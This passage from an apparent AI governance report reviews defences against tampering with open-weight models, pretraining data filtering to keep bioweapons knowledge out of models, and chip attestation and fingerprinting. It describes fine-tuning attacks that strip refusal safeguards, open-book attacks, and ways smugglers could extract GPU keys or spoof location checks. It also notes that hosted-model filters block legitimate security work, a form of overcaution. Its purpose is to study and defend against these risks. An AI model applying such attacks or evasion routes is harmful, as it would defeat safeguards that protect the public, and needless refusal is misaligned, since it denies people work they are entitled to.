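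TAR's benefit may be larger than it appears in the main result. When Hossain and colleagues marked the same kind of answers with a different automatic scorer, the TAR model averaged 0.41 under malicious tampering, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of that difference could be because the TAR model is weaker and writes less convincing answers. Either way, few developers would publish a model that had lost around half its ability when a competitor's undamaged model was available.

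The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' ability scores from around 40 per cent to below 10 per cent, and tampering still brought their harm scores to 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

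Some of these defences help against weak tampering. In one trial, the researchers allowed at most 64 steps of fine-tuning, with harmful examples making up only 2 per cent of the data, and adjusted the defences to suit these limits. Booster cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. At full strength, the same form of tampering raised the harm score of every defended model in this trial to at least 0.82. A developer might still want such a defence to protect customers who fine-tune on data they haven't checked carefully.

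TamperBench mainly tested small models, and it covered defences that make a model refuse requests, not ones that keep knowledge out of it. Preliminary trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), 40 times as many as the largest model in those trials. The hardware needed to retrain a model that large may protect it better than any of the defences, at least from individuals, but only until a better-equipped group retrains it and posts the result.

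### The sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems, arranged by stage in a model's life.

| Stage | Open questions |
|---|---|
| Training data | For which harms does filtering work? Can it cope with more languages, media and larger models? Can dangerous abilities arise from harmless data? |
| Training methods | How can unlearning resist tampering? Can developers change a model's beliefs without side effects? Can a model resist using harmful information it looks up? |
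| Testing under tampering | What should a common test contain? Which modifications reveal the worst case? How can testers find the most informative attacks and defences? How can they check thousands of models? |
| Staged release | Could users reconstruct parts that the developer holds back? Can a split model run cheaply enough? Are hardware locks or encryption practical? |
| Tracing models | Can marks in the weights survive modification? Can investigators work out which model came from which? Can developers prove how they trained one? |

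No matter how developers keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject, it may still answer questions about that subject well if someone gives it a textbook or connects it to the web. Some unlearning methods reduced this problem, but further training removed the benefit.

Staged release would postpone the problem of tampering. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could run the full model without the developer's cooperation. The two parts would have to exchange data for every word fragment, which would slow the model, and researchers don't know how much a developer must hold back to prevent users from rebuilding the missing part. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for it. Existing tools for this kind of computation can handle tens of millions of weights, far too few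 for any leading model. Casper and colleagues regard these arrangements as intermediate steps, during which a developer can watch how people use a model before deciding whether to release it fully.

Developers have published very little about how they safeguard open-weight models. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded text models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six described some selection of training data for safety, but none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning, though the other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. The Singapore Consensus describes this kind of analysis as necessary for judging the worst that an open-weight model could do. Any large developer could produce such an analysis now, unlike a tamper-proof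 model.

### How long a hosted model's safeguards matter

A hosted model's safeguards matter only until an open-weight model catches up. Estimates of that delay range from about two to ten months, depending on what researchers measure.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days from when a publicly available hosted model first scored as well on a common index to when the open-weight model's developer published its weights. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The later figure of 93 days, for 3 December, is larger only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. The lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

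Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, is six to seven months behind, compared with an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

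Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or accidentally, so the private tests are probably more reliable.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is more critical of efforts to restrict Anthropic's strongest model. That criticism goes too far if defenders use this time well. In July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American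 models averaged 28.5. A company with an old, badly protected network was safer while only hosted models with filters could complete the remaining steps.

The delay leaves little margin, however. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Price is no barrier either. One run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. All of these measurements concern hacking or general ability, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so the delay could be quite different for help with biological weapons.

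### The dispute over open release

People who favour open release value the same lack of developer control that makes safeguards weak. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. The developer cannot change or withdraw a copy that users have downloaded. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks in June 2026, its customers had to find alternatives, whereas a company running downloaded weights would have carried on as before.

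Outside researchers also need weights to study how a model works internally. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent groups do safety research on a model close to the best available, and some of AISI's own research depends on open weights. Casper and colleagues add that keeping powerful models closed could concentrate a great deal of power in a few companies. The economic benefits are harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models specifically. But GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before.

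The main reply is that a mistaken release is permanent, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Some harm is already occurring. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar hosted ones. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but argued that waiting for clear evidence would be a serious mistake when a release cannot be undone.

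Moonshot's stated principle for releasing a model is that open weights should not extend what AI can do in hacking, and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind hosted models that have been public for at least three months. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company also removed hacking-related material from the training data, but the released model still solved 81 per cent of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test. Maier calls the company's argument serious but points out that outsiders cannot check a comparison made on an internal test.

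The principle also has a more basic problem. It compares an open-weight model's abilities with a hosted model's, when it should compare them with what a criminal can actually get out of the hosted model. This argument for open release therefore gets weaker as hosted safeguards improve. If the safeguards work, the hosted model's full hacking ability has been available to approved users for three months and to hardly anyone else, so an open-weight model of slightly lower ability would add a lot to what criminals have. The open release adds much less if the safeguards are easy to get round.

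Moonshot also argues, more convincingly, that open access helps defenders, such as people who check old software that rarely gets a security review. Filters on hosted models currently block much legitimate security work, and a researcher who fails a company's vetting can download Kimi instead. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends partly on who can act faster on a newly found flaw, since an attacker needs only one that works, while a defender has to get the fix to every user.

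Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case, allowing wider access to models whose developers have shown that the risks are manageable and restricting access to the rest. No common standard exists for what a developer would have to show, so one company can openly release the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. Several developers are only months apart, so if the most careful one holds back, it delays an open release only until the next developer is ready, unless governments can impose the same limits on all of them.

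## Can a model be kept from learning dangerous knowledge?

In tests on narrow factual subjects, such as the parts of virology relevant to weapons, leaving the material out of the training data has resisted tampering better than safeguards added after training. But someone who has the missing texts can still train a downloaded model on them, and in one case this cost less than $100.

A model that never learned the subject has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover, unlike a model that has undergone refusal training or unlearning.

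### Filtering 400 million documents

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep language models with 6.9 billion weights from learning information related to biological weapons, without making them less able in other ways. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford.

For the first step of their pipeline, the researchers had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The list had about 6,000 terms and the training data had more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project. A program searched every document for the terms and approved any with fewer than two of them, which was about nine in ten. This step takes so little computing power that it doesn't need AI chips.

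A word list cannot distinguish a weapons manual from a leaflet on food poisoning, so the pipeline can send the remaining documents to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the pipeline drops those that score above a threshold. Running the classifier took about 0.83 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model.

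The researchers then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), with the last 50 billion in a final stage that had more instructional and specialist material. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models got as much training as an unfiltered one.

They tried two filters. The stronger one skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main data and 9.36 per cent of the final stage. The weaker one used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. Much of the discarded text was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project's filter catches 98 per cent of hazardous biology documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flags is hazardous.

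### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless but closely related to dangerous subjects, so the test measures dangerous knowledge indirectly, without publishing it. However, a model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing at random. The team therefore kept only 868 questions whose answers other models could not guess from the choices alone. They also tested the models on 1,076 questions in a harder format, in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

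In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. For comparison, they applied circuit-breaking to an unfiltered model. This safeguard scrambles a finished model's internal values when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any tampering, circuit-breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the ordinary multiple-choice questions.

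The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit-breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. So a company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

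Ten thousand training steps are a small obstacle to a deliberate attacker. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single run of that length costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be harder to get than the computing. WMDP's harmless data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble.

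### The open-book problem

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An assistant with a search tool could find the same kind of text on its own.

The researchers point out that a person who can find a paper through a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That limits the harm the model adds, but a novice may need someone to explain the paper and apply it to a particular problem, and a filtered model with good general abilities might do that. The developer of a hosted model could also use this weakness to advantage, by training one filtered model for everyone and connecting it to a restricted database only for vetted customers, such as vaccine researchers.

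Circuit-breaking does help here. Models with this safeguard resisted giving the right answer even when the abstract contained it, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks tested. But no model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with showing it the abstract. The two safeguards together are most useful against people who can write prompts but won't retrain the model, and the developer of a hosted model can already restrict those people in other ways.

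The team had also hoped that teaching the models false information would work better than only withholding the real information. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in the other, and added the altered documents to the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

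### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents throws away useful text, and it misses dangerous passages in documents that are otherwise harmless. Models can learn from such stray passages. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their classifier marks the words that carry medical knowledge, and the training program either ignores the marked words when it adjusts the weights or blanks them out. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, which had up to 1.8 billion weights, were too weak to test on subjects that are actually dangerous.

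After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because leading models are far larger than those tested.

The slowdown doesn't mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much work. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the one trained on text with blanked-out words needed 13 times as much data to catch up as a model that had gone through unlearning, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

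Rathi and Radford also tested the common worry that a model ignorant of a subject will not know when to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with blanked-out words refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think that a model can learn to notice when a question is about something it has never seen, which is enough for a blanket refusal. The filtered models had a harder time telling one medical specialty from another, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of the missing subject.

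*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with active suppression, in which the training program pushes the model away from predicting the removed text. With filtering alone, the largest model matched an unfiltered one after further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. With suppression added, this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only 0.01 per cent of the original training.

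These figures are far from the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies removed different subjects from models of different sizes and used different definitions of recovery. Predicting medical prose as well as before is probably easier than passing a test of specialist facts. Filtering beat unlearning wherever researchers compared the two, but there is no single figure for how long its effect lasts.

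Some biology models learn from protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers typically publish the weights. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely changed their predictions for others, and the gap widened as the models grew. But restoring the lost performance cost at most $79, even for the largest model, partly because most viral sequences are public. The researchers suggest also restricting access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Because the estimated cost rose with model size, filtering might be a bigger obstacle in a much larger model, but nobody has tested that.

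### Knowledge in removable parts

Some developers will want to offer the dangerous knowledge to trusted customers, and filtering would force them to train a second model. A newer approach trains one model but steers the dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer can delete.

Shilov and colleagues trained a network on Wikipedia, with a few of its components reserved for biology. For articles labelled as biology, the training program adjusted only the reserved weights. For text labelled as safe, it switched those weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. The remaining model, with 254 million weights, needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover its knowledge of biology, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had undergone unlearning needed 50. General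 learning took about 5 or 6 per cent more computing with this method.

This method still works when some data is mislabelled, which is a serious problem for filters. In a trial with English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to confine Spanish to a reserved part of the model, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mainly changes those weights.

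Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to the network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. During training, a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the main network. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 combinations, and a vaccine laboratory could have the virology module without the nuclear one. A developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights.

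With complete labels, the modular model worked about as well as training a separate filtered model for each customer, and it took a fifth of the computing for the five combinations the researchers compared. With half the labels missing, it did much better, scoring 0.60 against the filtered model's 0.85. Roland and colleagues' score is the fraction of its training an ordinary model would have completed when it predicted the forbidden text equally well, so lower is better.

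Roland and colleagues' largest model had 5 billion weights. Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many, and they do not know whether the trend continues at that scale or whether refusal training and other later training would blur the separation. To test whether the models could recover the knowledge, they fine-tuned them on only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more resources to get some of it back.

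*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model after the model has learned it. The method is for "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Further training directs hazardous material to designated experts and teaches the others to work without them, so that the others' hazardous knowledge fades. Developers would not have to train a new model from scratch, but the method leaves the shared parts of the network unchanged, so any hazardous knowledge stored there could remain after the designated experts are deleted.

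### What developers say they remove

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all said they filter training data for harmful content. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they checked the result.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that for gpt-oss, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology, so the halving had made no substantial difference. That is easy to believe, since a fact that appears in a hundred documents would still appear in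 about fifty after the halving.

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one of each pair on data filtered to remove information about the same four kinds of weapon. The filter lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25, so the filter removed about a third of what the model knew beyond chance, with no significant loss elsewhere. The researchers present this as research and do not say that Anthropic's released models go through the same filter.

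Their work also shows how hard it is to check a filter before training a model with it. On a test made of machine-written examples, the most accurate of their six classifiers was a large model given written rules. Adding it as a second check made the final filter worse, and the trained model had slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained with no filter. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the machine-written ones.

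A developer can say it filters its training data without removing dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content, but leaves detection of "individual harms" to future work. Developers of biology models have been more specific about what they exclude. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

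The risk of censorship is another reason to want a public account of what a filter removes. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods can serve censors, points out that the same tools can delete a historical event or a political viewpoint. If the resulting data set is public, other developers may train on it without knowing it was altered. A user who gets a poor answer cannot easily tell whether the model is weak or somebody removed the subject from the training data.

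### Skills, attitudes and inference

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in relatively few documents, but it has done badly with attitudes. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found no consistent gain in tamper resistance. They suggest that insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so there are no particular documents to remove. This explanation fits the results but is still a hypothesis.

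Hacking is a harder case because it draws on ordinary programming, which developers want to keep. Casper and colleagues list it among the open questions. Roland and colleagues used one of their modules to remove cybersecurity knowledge, but the material was academic papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could hack into systems. The main example from a commercial product, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is discouraging because the model could still write most of the exploits in the company's own test. Without an unfiltered version for comparison, nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much the filtering achieved.

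Science has a milder form of the same problem. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share too many words and ideas for a filter to separate them. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before each one during training, so that the model learns what to refuse without losing the science. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and Chen and colleagues object to marking in general because a jailbreak might bring that knowledge out. For an open-weight model, marking gives up the main advantage of filtering.

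A capable model might also work out what its developer left out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred general facts from hints scattered across their training data, so a model might still piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that a filter had approved. Rathi and Radford worry that very capable models could learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They did not test either possibility on models that capable.

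The nearest evidence, from protein models, is mixed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models did worse on those families, and training on the remaining viruses did not make up the loss. But when they fine-tuned a fully filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed, it made up 63 per cent of its original shortfall in predicting the effects of viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training still did better. Protein models don't reason in words, so both results are weak evidence about a model that can plan an investigation. The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to answer the question, since their developers stopped training soon after the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on the standard test.

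Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would be useful even if a strong model could reconstruct the missing facts. The model would have to reason at length to do so, which would give a classifier much more text in which to detect the attempt. This helps only with hosted models.

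## Can a chip prove what it is and what software it runs?

Recent data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google can prove what they are and what software they run, provided nobody has opened them up. Their makers built this feature mainly to protect cloud customers. Proposals to govern chips would use it to check on the chips' owners, who can take the chips to a laboratory and open them.

Any rule about individual chips needs proof of what each chip is and what software it runs. For example, a government that lets a company use a particular GPU in Malaysia has to know that the chip in use is that GPU, and that the owner has not replaced the software that enforces the rule.

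### Keys and signed firmware

The proof relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of linked numbers called keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

Nvidia fuses keys into each of its GPUs, including a private key unique to that chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's security, explains that only one small processor inside the chip can read this private key. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the key, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.

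At start-up, the chip first runs a short program built permanently into the silicon. This program checks the maker's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that piece does the same for the one after it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from Nvidia (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), adds that the hardware blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the chip restarts.

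These checks stop the owner from running altered firmware, but they don't show a remote party which version is running. An old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. Attestation lets the remote party check the version.

### One attestation exchange

Suppose a bank rents an H100 from a cloud company and wants to check the chip before sending it customer records. Gu and colleagues traced most of the steps in this check.

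A program on the bank's rented machine, called the verifier, first collects the chip's five certificates. Each one authenticates the next, from Nvidia's master certificate down to the certificate for the key the chip will use to sign its reply. The verifier uses its own copy of the master certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the one supplied. It checks the signatures, then checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

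The verifier then challenges the chip to report on itself, sending a new random number that the chip must include in its reply. This prevents anyone from passing off a recording of an earlier reply. The reply contains 64 measurements, each with a hash, which is a short code computed from a piece of firmware or a group of settings. Changing a single character of the firmware would give a completely different hash. The chip derives the signing key from both its built-in secret and its firmware, so altered firmware would also produce the wrong key.

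Finally, the verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for that version, and compares them with the reply. The chip fails if there is even one mismatch. If everything matches, the bank can use the chip.

The bank now knows that it has a genuine H100 with approved firmware, but a regulator running the same check would learn nothing about what the chip was computing. Ansari cites a judgement that workloads cannot yet be checked in detail without looking at the customer's code or data.

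The exchange also depends heavily on Nvidia, which issues the certificates, runs the revocation server and publishes the correct hashes. A bank will usually accept that, but China's government might not, because Nvidia is subject to American law and Gu and colleagues found its system proprietary and hard to inspect. CNAS points to Caliptra, a chip-security specification that anyone can examine. An open design would help, but a buyer would still have to trust that the factory had followed it.

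### Where these parts are already in use

Besides the iPhones and PC games already mentioned, CNAS gives the example of Google, which remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The phones and games are closer parallels to AI governance, because their checks also guard against the person holding the device. But someone who defeats those checks gains only an unapproved app or an unfair win, which hardly justifies an attack that needs a laboratory. A data centre full of smuggled chips would justify far more effort.

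Chip makers offer attestation on AI chips mainly as part of confidential computing, which keeps data secret even while a program is using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware encrypts a customer's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. The GPU releases its session keys only after it passes attestation. Nvidia says Apple now runs some of its AI features this way on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud.

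The makers' documents show how widely the technology has spread. The table draws on Nertney and Mandakolathur; Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*; AMD's 2026 brochures for its MI350P card and Helios system; and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

| Chips | What the maker offers |
|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, including the H100 | Attestation; confidential computing on one GPU, or on eight with unencrypted links between them |
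| Nvidia Blackwell | The same, with encrypted links between up to eight GPUs |
| Nvidia Rubin | Attestation; confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| AMD MI350P | Signed firmware and attestation; confidential computing when paired with AMD's own main processors |
| AMD MI455X, used in Helios | Attestation, including while the chip is running; encrypted memory and links |
| Google's TPUs, from the sixth generation | Attestation using factory-installed keys tied to Google's Titan security chip |

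Google's own systems did the checking when it published its document in November 2025, though it planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence.

Nvidia's documents show that its confidential computing now supports several GPUs at once, although Ansari described the lack of this support as its central limitation in April 2026. Even so, for a training run on 100,000 chips, a regulator would have to combine reports from about 1,400 racks of 72 chips each.

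The loss of speed is not much of an obstacle. *Crypto x AI* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, reports that encrypting the connection between the processor and the GPU slows a model with 8 billion weights by less than 7 per cent, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

### When the owner is the suspect

Confidential computing protects a customer from other customers and from the cloud company's staff and software. *Crypto x AI* explains that chipmakers design it to resist software attacks, which is why they and the cloud companies offer it together. The cloud company's role includes keeping strangers away from the machines. Google likewise counts the guarded buildings around its TPUs among its protections. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's version covers basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connection between the processor and the GPU, but not sophisticated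 ones.

A smuggler has the chip, plenty of time and no guard watching. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access and advanced equipment could extract a chip's keys. Opening a modern GPU is difficult, and Gu and colleagues note a high chance of ruining it. But a smuggler who succeeded could put the key in another computer, leave that computer in Malaysia to answer challenges with correct signatures, and take the GPU to China.

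The owner would have to repeat this for each GPU. Nvidia could revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only if it found out about the theft.

Owners also have simpler ways to avoid these checks. Confidential computing does not guarantee that a machine stays available. If a cloud company unplugs a machine that a bank is using, the bank is merely inconvenienced, but if a smuggler unplugs a GPU, the regulator has no reply to check. Regulators would then need a rule for missing replies, such as requiring an inspection or letting the chip's operating licence expire. Confidential mode is also optional. Nvidia could presumably make it compulsory in future firmware, but owners would still have chips with signed firmware that lets them leave it off.

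### Telling chips apart without a key

Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical characteristics instead of a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and software can measure some of them. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used small differences in speed within a GPU to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web page.

Tee and Happel's program makes a GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The number each unit reads depends on when it reaches the counter, and the order of arrival varies from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times with varying delays and joins the results into a long list of numbers, the fingerprint. The delays depend on a seed, a starting number chosen by whoever is checking the chip. A new seed gives a new fingerprint, so an owner cannot record one reply and reuse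 it in later checks.

Before selling a chip, the maker would run the program on it with many seeds and store the results. A trusted server would later send the chip one of those seeds, using each only once, and compare the reply with the stored result. Recording enough fingerprints looks practical, since one run takes about 2.9 seconds. Weekly checks over five years would need 260 seeds, and running each seed eight times would take about 100 minutes per chip.

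The researchers tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran the program on each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. Eight runs from each set of ten served as the record and the other two as tests. The researchers matched each test fingerprint to the most similar one on record for the same seed. This identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. When they took two test runs and kept the better match, the method was right every time.

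Twenty-four chips are far too few to show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands. Even for the perfect score, the 95 per cent confidence interval goes down to 98.5 per cent. A larger collection will contain more chips that resemble one another, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip to tell them apart.

A real check would also differ from the test because the server would know which GPU should be answering and would have to decide whether the reply was close enough. A smuggler with thousands of GPUs could look for the one that best imitated the missing chip, and the tests do not show how often that would work. Tee and Happel also did not test whether fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, changes temperature, travels or restarts.

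The researchers also want to use the same exchange to limit how far away the chip can be, by timing its reply. The hardest problem may be that the chip spends most of that time computing the fingerprint, and they warn that an owner might find a way to run the program faster. Running it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel another 4,300 km each way. The owner could then move the GPU to another country without the reply arriving late.

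The method would also fail if somebody could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without detailed knowledge of the GPU's internals, so they cannot yet rule this out. They suggest writing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so an owner who had defeated all the known ones could still face a new one.

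### Locks, seals and inspectors

A reliable fingerprint would make stolen keys less useful, but it would not stop an owner from opening a chip to disable some other control.

Tamper resistance is meant to keep the chip's owner out. CNAS suggests sturdy enclosures around chips or servers. These can deter people even if they are breakable, as long as opening them is expensive or likely to destroy the chip. The US federal standard FIPS 140-3 already defines four security levels for secure processors. Ansari describes a more ambitious proposal called FlexHEG, in which a second processor in a sealed casing supervises the AI chip. If it detects an intrusion, it erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG's designers say that high physical security could take several years to achieve. False alarms would also have to be very rare, since each one could ruin an expensive chip.

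For companies and non-state groups, Ansari wants enough tamper resistance to make cheating cost more than complying. For states, Ansari's standard is tamper evidence, which is less demanding for the hardware but takes more human work, because someone has to check whether the seals are broken.

Inspectors would first need a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction, so they know which chips should be in the building. They would also need the right to enter at short notice, examine the chips and their seals, and take some chips apart. Between visits, they would need cameras or other monitoring. A single announced visit could miss smuggling. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

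Inspectors could open a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose an owner has tampered with 1 per cent of the chips in a large data centre, and a close examination always reveals tampering. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is 0.99ⁿ, so examining about 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only 0.1 per cent, inspectors need to examine about 3,000. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale tampering, which an owner would need to hide a major training run. It would miss a backdoor inserted at the factory if inspectors only compared chips with one another, because all of them would have it.

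Ansari cites one study that found no technological obstacle to periodic data-centre inspections. But the designers of a framework for AI audits judged its most demanding level not yet feasible. That level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplements its site visits with records of nuclear material, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, and it depends on states' consent. A chip inspectorate would need similar consent before it could examine anything abroad.

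### Chips already sold

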